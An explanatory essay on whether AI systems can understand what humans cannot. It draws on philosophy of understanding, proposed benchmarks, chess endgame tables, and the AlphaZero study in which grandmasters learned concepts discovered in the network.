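# Can AI systems understand what humans cannot, and what would count as evidence?

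## What understanding means, and four ways a thing can exceed human grasp

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outperform every human at certain tasks, such as chess and Go, and often nobody, including their makers, can fully explain why their outputs are right. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of any particle physics experiment, the products of any chemical reaction and the function of any protein, but gives no reasons. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine someone asking the oracle for a vaccine against a new virus and getting one that works. They argue that people should use the vaccine, but that nobody could explain why it works or carry on without the oracle.

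Does the oracle understand chemistry, or does it only give correct answers about it? If there is something to understand, could people come to understand it too? Both answers depend on what "understand" means, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about that.

### Being right, knowing and understanding

*Performance* is how often a system's outputs are right on a stated set of tasks. A system is *superhuman* at a task if it does better than the best humans, as a pocket calculator does at long division. Being superhuman at one task doesn't imply that a system does well at any other.

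Knowledge requires more than being right, since a lucky guess can also be right. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) recounts the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. A common variant replaces justification with reliability, so that knowledge is a true belief formed in a way that generally produces true ones. Such knowledge passes easily from one person to another. A chemist who has good grounds to trust the oracle, and hears from it that a compound is toxic, knows that the compound is toxic. Heidari and Mohseni contrast knowledge, which testimony can provide, with understanding, which requires the inquirer's own grasp. Doctors have long relied on knowledge without full understanding. They used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and they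 still prescribe lithium without one.

Accounts of understanding commonly start from the idea that to understand is to see how things are connected. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare a novice driver with a mechanic. The driver knows the rule that you pull over if the temperature gauge is in the red. The mechanic knows that fluid circulates to cool the engine, that the radiator cools the fluid, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow. Both stop the car at the right moment, but only the mechanic can say which repair would help. *Understanding*, then, is a grasp of why something holds, and it comes in degrees. A person or system shows it by explaining the thing, predicting what changes when conditions change, and applying that grasp to new problems.

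Understanding may also be compatible with a good deal of error. Barman and colleagues point out that science relies on idealised models and on theories that later turned out to be false, so if understanding required truth throughout, much of past and present science would have produced none. Some philosophers reply that idealisations help only through their accurate parts. The kind of errors a machine makes is probably better evidence of whether it understands than the number. Queloz and Beckmann expect an agent that understands a subject to fail in a pattern, at the points where its picture of the subject is too simple, and an agent that doesn't understand it to fail erratically.

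### Abilities, internal models and conscious grasp

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, a review that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, sort the rival accounts with the help of two made-up programs. Both predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula

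d = ½ × g × t²

where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance and real measurements include it. A researcher who equates understanding with test scores will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Another, who looks at how the programs work, will say EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance and the table does not. The two agree on every fact. They disagree about whether the score *is* the understanding or only evidence of it, and unless they say so they will talk past each other.

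Barman and colleagues hold that the right abilities are enough for understanding, just as teachers judge a student's understanding by exam rather than by inspecting the brain. Critics of large language models, the text-producing systems behind today's chatbots, say that these systems only guess the next word, or that nothing in them resembles the processes of a brain. Barman and colleagues answer that nobody has shown why a different mechanism could not produce the same understanding. On their view, success on new cases can also count as evidence, which supports the sensible verdict that EQUATION understands more than LOOK-UP. For a time missing from the table, such as 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP gives nothing. The main difficulty is that any set of trials is finite, so somebody has to decide how far the ability extends beyond them. That is even harder when developers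 have tuned a system to the test meant to measure it.

Others treat these abilities as only a symptom of understanding, which they say consists in having an internal model of the subject that preserves its causes and dependencies. Queloz and Beckmann hold this view and explain why people care about the model. Nobody can watch a doctor handle every future emergency, so patients and colleagues probe for the internal model that would enable her to do so. Two doctors with the same record may differ in whether they have one. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment also separates understanding from ability. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, follows a book of instructions and passes out fitting Chinese replies. Searle claims that the man understands none of the Chinese.

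Having an inner model doesn't guarantee using it correctly, though. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Few people would say that person understands the law. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, combines the two accounts for language, treating reliable behaviour as necessary for understanding and internal representations as sufficient. Applied to gravitation, this would mean that the person who keeps misapplying the law never had the right representation.

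Some philosophers think that understanding also requires conscious grasp, such as being able to imagine what a fact describes. Someone who has read that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth still gains something on seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. If this kind of imagining is essential, a machine without experience would understand nothing, however well it performed. But people often feel that they understand things they do not, so the feeling itself is an unreliable sign of understanding. Other accounts require a certain kind of history. An image classifier sorts certain pictures into "class 949", and on some accounts this is a grasp of *strawberries* because real strawberries were at the start of the chain that produced the training pictures.

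Some of these criteria are easier to test than others. Researchers can test abilities directly by setting tasks. They can also look for an internal model, but the methods work only under limited conditions and often rely on correlations. There is no accepted measure of conscious experience. So if understanding requires consciousness, current experiments could show that an AI meets the other criteria, but not that it understands anything.

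### What is inside a neural network

Most of the AI systems in this debate are *neural networks*, which are programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. In an image classifier, the first numbers are the brightnesses of the pixels, and the last might be the probability that the picture shows a cat. *Training* sets the weights, which usually start at random. A training program compares the network's output for an example with the desired output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over many examples. The network's *activations* are the numbers its units compute while handling a particular input, so they change with every input even though the weights are fixed after training.

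Nobody writes the rules that such a network follows. An engineer can print out every weight and activation, but the printout doesn't explain what those rules are. The network may have learned something like LOOK-UP, something like EQUATION, or a *shortcut*, which is a pattern that gives right answers on familiar cases without tracking what makes them right. We can't tell which from low error on the training examples.

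Queloz and Beckmann have a proposal about why the result is so often illegible, and it can be put in terms of length. Let M be a model of some subject and D the data about it. L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to write down whatever the model fails to predict. The astronomer Tycho Brahe left two decades of planetary observations. Kepler's three laws are a short M, and with them in hand a few numbers per planet replace long columns of positions. Human minds, on this proposal, in effect look for the model that minimises

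L(D|M) + λ L(M)

where λ sets how heavily brevity counts. For humans it counts heavily: a model has to fit in memory, earn other people's trust in conversation, and get through the narrow channel of teaching. A system that optimises for prediction alone is under no such pressure, and it can settle on a model that is accurate, enormous and unreadable. Queloz and Beckmann call this "opaque understanding". The phrase takes for granted that the system does understand, which someone who requires explanation would dispute, and the argument is philosophical, with no experiment of their own behind it. Still, it gives a mechanism by which a machine could hold something real about the world in a form that no person could take in.

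### Two proposals for testing a machine

Krenn and colleagues wanted a criterion for understanding that they could apply from outside, and they took one from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. By their criterion, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to them when they can see its characteristic consequences in outline, without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can tell without calculating that heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside it.

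From this, Krenn and colleagues derive two conditions, either of which is enough for a machine to have scientific understanding. The first is that it can recognise such consequences of a theory and use them in a new context. The second is that it can transfer its understanding to a human expert. They designed a test for the second condition, in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a human referee then questions the teacher and student separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations across various contexts, the teacher understands the theory.

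The standard is demanding. Krenn and colleagues describe a program that solved an open problem in quantum physics and represented the solution so clearly that scientists found a new interference effect in it and could apply that effect elsewhere. They did not count this as understanding by the program, because an explanation in terms of quantum theory was missing. In 2022 they knew of no machine that qualified. But failing to meet the standard is weak evidence that a system lacks understanding. De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, stress that recognising consequences without calculation is a sufficient but not a necessary sign of intelligibility, and that it suits mathematical theories like those in physics. Biology or psychology may need other signs.

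Barman and colleagues found three faults in the test with the referee. A good teacher fails if the student is a poor learner, a teacher and student who are equally wrong pass because their explanations match, and "quality" in "various contexts" is so vague that the result depends on who referees. They would replace the referee with exams. The student takes an exam, talks with the teacher, and then takes a second exam on the same material with different questions. The improvement in score measures how much the student learned from the teacher. The teacher takes a separate exam. This design is cleaner, mainly because it tests understanding separately from skill at teaching.

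For that separate exam, Barman and colleagues propose a Scientific Understanding Benchmark with questions at three levels. *What* questions ask for facts, such as the charge of the electron. *Why* questions ask for explanations, such as why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate. *What-if* questions change the situation, such as asking what happens to the period of a weight bobbing on a spring if the spring is stiffer, or if it breaks. Experts in each field would write the questions and keep the answers off the internet, and the weighted score would give a degree of understanding instead of a yes or no. The paper presents a design and calls for volunteers, but reports no scores. The benchmark is limited because examiners can mark only what they know. Barman and colleagues suggest adding what-if questions that nobody can answer yet and marking them once scientists have found the answers. That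 would be slow, but it is the part of the benchmark that could detect understanding humans lack.

Krenn and colleagues also believe that a machine that truly understands something will always be able to pass it on to people, even if it is far beyond what experts understand now. They offer no argument for this, but if they are right, nothing that a machine understands is permanently out of human reach.

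### Four ways of exceeding human grasp

The phrase "what humans cannot understand" covers at least four situations, and the answer to whether an AI could understand such a thing is different in each.

Something is *new to humans* if nobody knows it yet but people could learn it. For example, a family has packed the car the same way for years when a visitor finds an arrangement that leaves room for the bicycle, and a minute later everyone sees why it fits. An AI could well understand something like this before any human does, but its lead would last only until somebody extracted the idea and taught it.

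Something is *too long to survey* if each step can be checked but no one person can take in the whole. In a large company's accounts, for example, an auditor can follow any single invoice, but nobody can keep all of them in mind at once. A machine can process what no individual can survey, but this alone doesn't show that it understands anything, since a program can add up the invoices without understanding the business. Humans may also understand something collectively even if no individual does. Heidari and Mohseni accept that a group can understand what no single member fully grasps, as long as the grasp really is spread among the members. They also relay a warning that if no member has to grasp anything, talk of the group's understanding is empty.

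The *imperceptible* depends on signals that human senses do not pick out unaided, such as a whistle that a dog can hear but its owner cannot. An AI can have access to such signals, but the barrier for humans is sensory, and instruments can often overcome it. A microphone and a screen will show the owner when the whistle sounds. Krenn and colleagues also suggest presenting scientific data through hearing and touch as well as sight, because the ear is good at picking out structure in repeating signals. Once people can perceive the signal, its meaning may turn out to be merely new to them.

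Finally, something is *closed to humans* if no human could grasp it, whatever the teaching, time or tools. By analogy, no amount of training will teach a cat what a mortgage is. Philosophers call such a limit cognitive closure, and they disagree about whether humans have any. Whether AI systems can understand anything closed to humans is unknown. Evidence is hard to find because when people fail to learn something, they might have succeeded with a better teacher or another decade.

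The oracle doesn't explain its vaccine, which is consistent with any of the four. The explanation may be a short reason that no biologist has thought of, a chain of ten million small interactions, a cue in the data that no person would notice, or something even harder to grasp.

### From "better than any human" to "understands more than any human"

The inference from the first of these phrases to the second needs testing. It is usually reasonable when applied to people. Queloz and Beckmann note that it is difficult, at least for humans, to explain, predict and cope with hard cases consistently without a working model of the subject, so a high score usually reflects understanding. But a machine can score highly without understanding. Chen and colleagues cite the American bar exam, on which the language model GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. A law graduate who scores that high usually also has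 knowledge, experience and an ability to handle new cases. GPT-4's score reflects no legal experience, and possibly less of that ability. LOOK-UP is a clear counterexample to the inference because it beats EQUATION by seven points but contains only a list of facts about falling objects.

Four kinds of evidence can be stronger than a score. A *changed-conditions test* alters the cases so that a shortcut and real understanding of the subject give different answers; one unlisted number is enough to expose LOOK-UP. Researchers can also inspect a network's internals, for instance by training a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a specified property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The same problem arises with the person whose brain stores Newton's law but doesn't use it.

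A *teaching test* checks whether knowledge taken from a machine helps a human or another system perform better on new cases. Success is strong evidence that the knowledge was real and merely new to humans. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the fault may lie with the student, the extraction method or the knowledge itself.

The remaining kind is checking without understanding. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still verify a completed one. Mathematicians can check their work far more strictly with a *proof assistant*, software such as Lean in which they write a proof so that a small program can check every step. Such a check can establish that a theorem holds without showing that anyone understands why. An *overseer*, the person or weaker model that must judge a stronger system's work, may have only this kind of checking to rely on.

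## Chess endgame tables: perfect play without concepts

Chess players use a real table that has no gaps and scores 100%, whereas LOOK-UP, the made-up table of falling objects, has gaps and scores 83%. When only a few pieces remain in a game, a computer can list every possible position. For each one, an *endgame table* (players usually say "tablebase") gives the result if both sides play perfectly and the number of moves it takes. A program that follows the table never throws away a win or a draw.

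### Working backwards from checkmate

The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed the method in 1965. Suppose White has a king and a queen, and Black has only a king. A program starts by listing every arrangement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Because the board is symmetrical, the program needs only 10 squares for the Black king, which leaves at most 60 for the White king and 62 for the queen. That makes 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements, some of which are illegal or duplicates.

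The program then marks every checkmate, meaning every position where White attacks the Black king and Black has no legal way out. From there it works backwards, one move at a time. When it is White's turn, the program marks the position as a win if at least one move leads to a position already marked as lost for Black. When it is Black's turn, it marks the position as lost only if every legal move leads to a marked win for White. The program stops when it finds nothing new to mark, and all the unmarked positions are draws.

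Here are six entries from such a table. Players name a square by its column (a to h) and its row (1 to 8).

| Step | White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c6 | b7 | b8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 0 | c6 | d7 | d8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 1 | c6 | h7 | b8 | White | Wins in 1 (queen to b7) |
| 1 | c6 | h7 | d8 | White | Wins in 1 (queen to d7) |
| 2 | c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | Loses in 1 |
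| 3 | c5 | h7 | c8 | White | Wins in 2 (king to c6) |

At step 2, Black's only legal moves are to b8 and d8, and the program has already marked both resulting positions as wins for White. At step 3, White can reach the step 2 position by moving the king, so White wins in two moves.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so programmers build the smaller tables first. Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about sixty. The tables for seven pieces, counting both kings, cover about 424 trillion positions. In 2012 Vladimir Makhnychev and Victor Zakharov of Moscow State University used a supercomputer to compute nearly all of these tables, which filled 140 terabytes. In 2018 Ronald de Man and Bojun Guo completed an 18.4-terabyte set that counts moves to the next capture or pawn move instead of to mate. Nobody has finished the eight-piece tables, which would cover about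 38 quadrillion positions.

The longest forced mate in the seven-piece tables takes 549 moves. The six-piece record is 262 moves, in an ending that Lewis Stiller analysed in 1991. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through Stiller's long wins and reported that a grandmaster understands the moves, though perfect, no better than a beginner does.

### What an expert could learn from a table

Two bishops against a knight is a much shorter ending. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive set-up, with the king and knight close together near a corner, that they believed the bishops could not break. Chess books accepted this until 1983, when Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed the whole ending and found that the bishops generally win, even against that defence. The win can take up to 78 moves, with up to 66 before White captures the knight or gives mate. Some of these wins conflicted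 with the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In 1988 the international chess federation extended the limit to 75 moves for this ending and five others, but it went back to fifty in 1992.

Donald Michie, an AI pioneer at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, wanted to know whether an expert could learn what was in Thompson's table. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) describe the ending as a possible "ultra-complex" domain, meaning one so complicated that people have no effective concepts for it and could not construct any without help. Their long-term aim was software that would find such concepts and teach them to experts.

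Their subject was John Roycroft, the editor of the endgame magazine *EG*, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar. He studied the ending, and the researchers later tested him. He could not master all of it, but he achieved "at least partial mastery". He also put some of what he had learned into words, dividing a sample win into five phases, and *EG* published detailed descriptions of how to win the ending. Roycroft credited this to "prolonged interaction" with the table.

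It is hard to say how much he mastered, since Michie and Hayes-Michie give neither his scores nor the hours he spent. He was also only one person. The part he learned was clearly new to humans. The rest may be too long to survey, or he may have needed a better teacher than a table, which gives the best move in any position but never the reason for it.

Krenn and colleagues propose that a machine has scientific understanding if it can transfer that understanding to a human expert. Roycroft learned from the table, but he devised the five phases himself, and the table contains no phases. So teaching an expert successfully doesn't show that the source understood what the expert learned.

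The researchers next studied queen against two bishops, another ending in which a computer had shown the textbooks to be wrong. They sent thirteen grandmasters a 71-move win from the table and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be made public. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had awed the others, but they may have had other reasons for not replying. A single line of best play is also hard to learn from, because it doesn't show why the alternatives fail.

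### Why perfect play is not enough

Asking about an unlisted case exposes LOOK-UP but not a complete endgame table, which lists every position it is supposed to cover. You can even use the table to answer some what-if questions. To find out what would happen if the knight stood one square to the left, you look up that position. No test that asks only for moves could distinguish the table from a player who understood the ending completely.

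Changing the rules reveals a difference between a table and a person who understands the endgame. Endgame tables assume that nobody can castle (a move that shifts the king and a rook together). Erik Pogosyants composed a puzzle in which White castles on the second move and gives checkmate. The table contains a different win, which takes 33 moves, but not his solution. Many tables also ignore the fifty-move rule, so they list some positions as wins that are draws in a real game. Someone who understood why the bishops beat the knight could at least start to work out which part of the plan takes too long, whereas a programmer has to recompute the table under the new rule.

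The table also contains no explanation of its moves. Each entry holds a result and a number, and nothing in it corresponds to an idea like "drive the knight away from its king". So perfect play is possible without the ability to explain it or adapt it to a new problem, which is enough to refute the claim that perfect performance entails understanding. Performance can still be evidence of understanding. The table works without concepts because somebody was able to list every case, which nobody can do for chess as a whole.

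### Truths without short reasons

A concept saves space. "The two kings may not stand next to each other" replaces a long list of forbidden positions. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave his name to a way of measuring how much space can be saved. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data x is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : program p prints x }

A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, and each program prints only one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

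Michie's colleague Stephen Muggleton wrote a program, CIGOL, that searched for concepts by looking for ways to shorten its descriptions. In one session the user gave it two illegal positions with a rook and two kings. The kings stood on c4 and d5 in the first position and on c5 and d6 in the second. CIGOL first proposed that every position with the kings on those two columns and the rook on the same square was illegal, which the user rejected. It then introduced a new relation, "p39", that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and prompted the user for a name. The user typed "adjacent". This was a real concept that made the description shorter, but it fell far short of explaining how to win a difficult ending.

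The endgame tables are extremely simple by Kolmogorov's measure, because a short program containing the rules of chess and the backward procedure can generate all the terabytes. Yet nobody who reads the program learns why a particular king move wins. Getting the answer requires running it, which means working through an enormous number of positions.

A reason must be quick to apply as well as short to be useful to a person. We can therefore look for the shortest program that gives the right move in any position within t steps. The backward procedure is enough if t is huge, and the 18.4-terabyte tables are enough if t is tiny. A player at the board would need something in between, such as a few pages of advice for finding the right move within minutes.

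Such advice exists for some endings, if the player doesn't need the fastest win. With a king and rook against a king, a player following the table wins in at most 16 moves. Beginners learn to force the lone king to the edge step by step, which takes longer but works every time. Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, proposed a way to extract plans of this kind automatically. Their method divides an ending into stages with different objectives and aims for play that, like a human expert's, reaches its goals reliably but not necessarily as fast as possible. So there may be a short explanation of why White wins even if there is none for why the win takes exactly 16 moves.

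Nobody has found any such advice for the 549-move mate, and there may be none. Proving that would require ruling out every short program, which isn't feasible. If there is none, the complete tree of Black's possible replies and White's answers still explains the result. Anyone who knows the rules can check any branch, though the whole tree is too long for a person to survey, like some computer proofs in mathematics. A more intelligent machine couldn't find a short reason either if none exists. It could store more of the tree than a person can, but the extra memory wouldn't give it more insight.

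### Networks have to compress

Unlike an endgame table, a neural network that plays chess is far too small to store every case. Leela Chess Zero, for example, is modelled on AlphaZero, the self-taught system whose concepts researchers later taught to grandmasters. One output of Leela's network gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and another predicts how many moves are left in the game (Haque, 2021). An endgame table records roughly the same two things, but the network has to compute them from the position. Leading chess programs now handle endings so well that access to the tables improves their play only slightly. Some of that skill comes from searching ahead during the game, but the rest must come from regularities that the networks learned in training.

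This is a good reason not to treat a network as a big table, but it doesn't show that the network understands chess, since a regularity can be short, accurate and shallow. In the ending of rook and bishop against two knights, the side with the rook wins 95% of positions. A program that always answers "the rook's side wins" would be right that often. It compresses billions of entries into one line but contains nothing about how to win. A network under pressure to be brief could learn many such shortcuts.

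The network's mistakes may be more informative, since Queloz and Beckmann think they should form a pattern if the network understands the game. Endgame tables are well suited to checking this because they give the right answer for every position. Haque judged Leela against them, and *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023) used them to compare Leela with Stockfish, another leading program. In a small enough ending, researchers could list every mistake a network makes and check whether the mistakes have something in common, such as a defence that the network always overrates.

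## AlphaZero: new chess concepts taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Leela's developers took as their model, learned chess without seeing a single human game. It has two parts. The first is a neural network with weights θ, which takes a position z and computes

(p, v) = f_θ(z)

where p gives a probability for each possible move and v is the expected result of the game. The second part is a search program that looks ahead along promising sequences of moves, uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and revises its choice of move accordingly.

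AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself. Training then adjusts the weights to bring p closer to the search's choices and v closer to the games' results. The network gradually learns to predict immediately what the search took longer to find. A better network improves the next search, so the cycle can continue for a long time.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether a network trained like this learns anything resembling human chess concepts. They took positions from 100,000 human games and used ordinary programs to compute the value of many familiar concepts in each position, such as whether a player still has both bishops, how freely the pieces can move, and whether the king is in check. Then they trained linear probes to predict those values from AlphaZero's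 activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

Probes could at least partly detect many of the concepts in AlphaZero's network. They did badly on a network with random weights and on the raw description of the board, so the information became accessible only through what the network had learned. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. The researchers also fitted AlphaZero's expected result v using only the difference in pieces between the two sides. After 128,000 steps, the resulting piece values were close to the ones beginners learn.

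Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. The version at 16,000 steps, which he thought valued pieces only crudely, lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000. Later versions mainly improved at evaluating attacks on the king.

This is good evidence that the network found some of the same regularities as human players without human examples to copy. But probes like these can find only concepts that people have already defined. Their accuracy typically stopped improving around the tenth of the network's twenty main layers, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something other than the concepts tested. McGrath and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need predefined concepts, but most of the patterns it found in the later layers remained unexplained.

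### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that such a list leaves out. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they draw two overlapping circles, M for what machines know and H for what humans know. The earlier probes tested for concepts in the overlap, M∩H. Schut and colleagues wanted to find what is in M−H, the knowledge that machines have and humans don't. They include in it new ways of reasoning with familiar ideas, as well as entirely new ideas.

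Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that the concept is useful for some task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. Someone who has grasped the concept of a beak, for instance, can use it to pick out beaks on birds they have never seen. In practice, Schut and colleagues require that a concept be transferable to another agent, who can then use it to solve new problems.

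To find candidate concepts, the researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, rated 75 points apart, preferred different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker. The difference between the two versions reflects what AlphaZero learned late in training, which is less likely to be elementary.

In each position the search had considered many continuations. The researchers compared the one it preferred with one it rated worse, and looked for a direction in the activations that set them apart. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations in some layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of the worse one. The concept is a list of weights w, one per activation, that solves this problem:

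minimise ‖w‖₁ such that w · z⁺ₜ ≥ w · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

The product w · z multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, as a linear probe does. The total measures how strongly the concept is present, and the constraints require that it be no lower in the preferred line than in the other line at every step. ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, which is how the method enforces the "unit" part of the definition. The problem is *convex*, meaning that if no small change can improve a solution, that solution is the best one overall, so a computer can find it reliably.

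Here is a made-up example with three activations.

| | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | 4, 6, 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 0, 2, −3 |
| After move 2 | 3, 7, 2 | 2, 5, 2 | 1, 2, 0 |

As written, the constraints allow w to be all zeros, so a working version must require a gap between the two lines. If the gap must be at least 1, the smallest solution is w = (0, 0.5, 0). It uses only the second activation, which is higher by 2 in the preferred line both times.

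Two refinements make the method more useful. Some good plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the inequality is reversed. The researchers also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branch off from it later on, which adds constraints:

w · z⁺ₜ ≥ w · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t up to T and every j up to T − 5

where j is the move at which the worse line branches off. More constraints leave less room for a w that fits by accident.

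One of the two layers has 16,384 activations, while a single position yields perhaps a few hundred constraints. With so many weights to adjust, some w will still nearly always fit, whether or not there is an idea behind the move. Finding a vector is therefore very weak evidence of a concept, and the case for these concepts depends on the later tests.

### Testing the candidates on another AI

Schut and colleagues first tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an AI. They searched for other positions in which the same w satisfied the constraints and used them as puzzles, with AlphaZero's moves as the answers. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that could play chess but chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest.

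A pupil might improve because its teacher is stronger, whatever the lesson. To check this, the researchers trained other pupils on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the results they show, pupils trained on a concept improved more on unseen puzzles for that concept than pupils trained on random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of puzzles brought them to a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. They also improved more on random positions, so part of what they gained wasn't specific to the concept. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

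The second test was for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected the activations for 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and for as many from AlphaZero's games, then counted the independent directions in which each set varied. (The points (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) vary in one direction, and adding (0, 1) makes it two.) In layer 19 they counted 7,857 directions for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, about 5% more. They then asked how well each concept could be rebuilt from k of the human directions h, and how well from k of AlphaZero's directions a:

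novelty = min_β ‖w − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min_γ ‖w − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

Each term is the smallest error achievable when reconstructing the concept from one set of games. A positive score means that the concept can be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both tests.

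This measure of novelty is objective but indirect. H was meant to be everything humans know, but the measure replaces it with the activations that grandmaster games produce in AlphaZero's own network. An idea that grandmasters understand but seldom get the chance to play could therefore pass as new. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably gives the AlphaZero directions some advantage. Grandmasters could better judge whether an idea was new to them.

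### Four grandmasters

The preprint names the four participants as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All are current or former holders of a world title. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts.

In the first phase, the players received about four puzzles per concept and chose a move in each. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned each puzzle to the first or third phase and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

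| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Every player improved. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one of the published positions, White is about to make its 37th move, and its queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's exposed king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen back to White's first row so that the pieces can regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to prepare, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole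 board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

In another position, the decisive detail is a single pawn move. On move 9, one of the grandmasters put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, and retreats to e3 only after Black attacks it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6. This weakens the shelter around Black's king, although it seems to achieve nothing except to let Black move a pawn. Four moves later, the weakness allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a poor trade, and stand better. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

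The players described the ideas as "clever" and "very nice", and one called a move "something new". They also found the puzzles hard. One wrote that a position was "very complicated" and that it was not easy to understand what to do. They didn't always agree with AlphaZero. In the preprint, one player called its choice of g4 "practically definitely a wrong move".

### Did they learn a concept?

The numbers are small, and Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and a proof of concept. They report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small for the published counts. Scores rose on 8 concepts, fell on 2 and stayed the same on 3, with 11 more correct answers in all, so the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The gain could still be significant with the larger error, but by a much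 smaller margin. A cruder check uses only the direction of change. If the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to go up or down, at least eight would have gone up between 5 and 6% of the time.

A bigger weakness is that the published study describes no human control group. The AI pupils had one, which was important because studying a concept also improved their play on unrelated positions. The human equivalent would be grandmasters who study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions between the two tests. Without that comparison, the gain might come from practice with this sort of puzzle, or from a general lesson such as "look for the quiet move that seems to waste time". Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility and reply, reasonably but not conclusively, that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway.

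At least one participant, Kramnik, also already knew AlphaZero's style well because he had analysed its games for the earlier study. The journal version doesn't connect names with scores, so nobody outside the project can tell how this affected the results.

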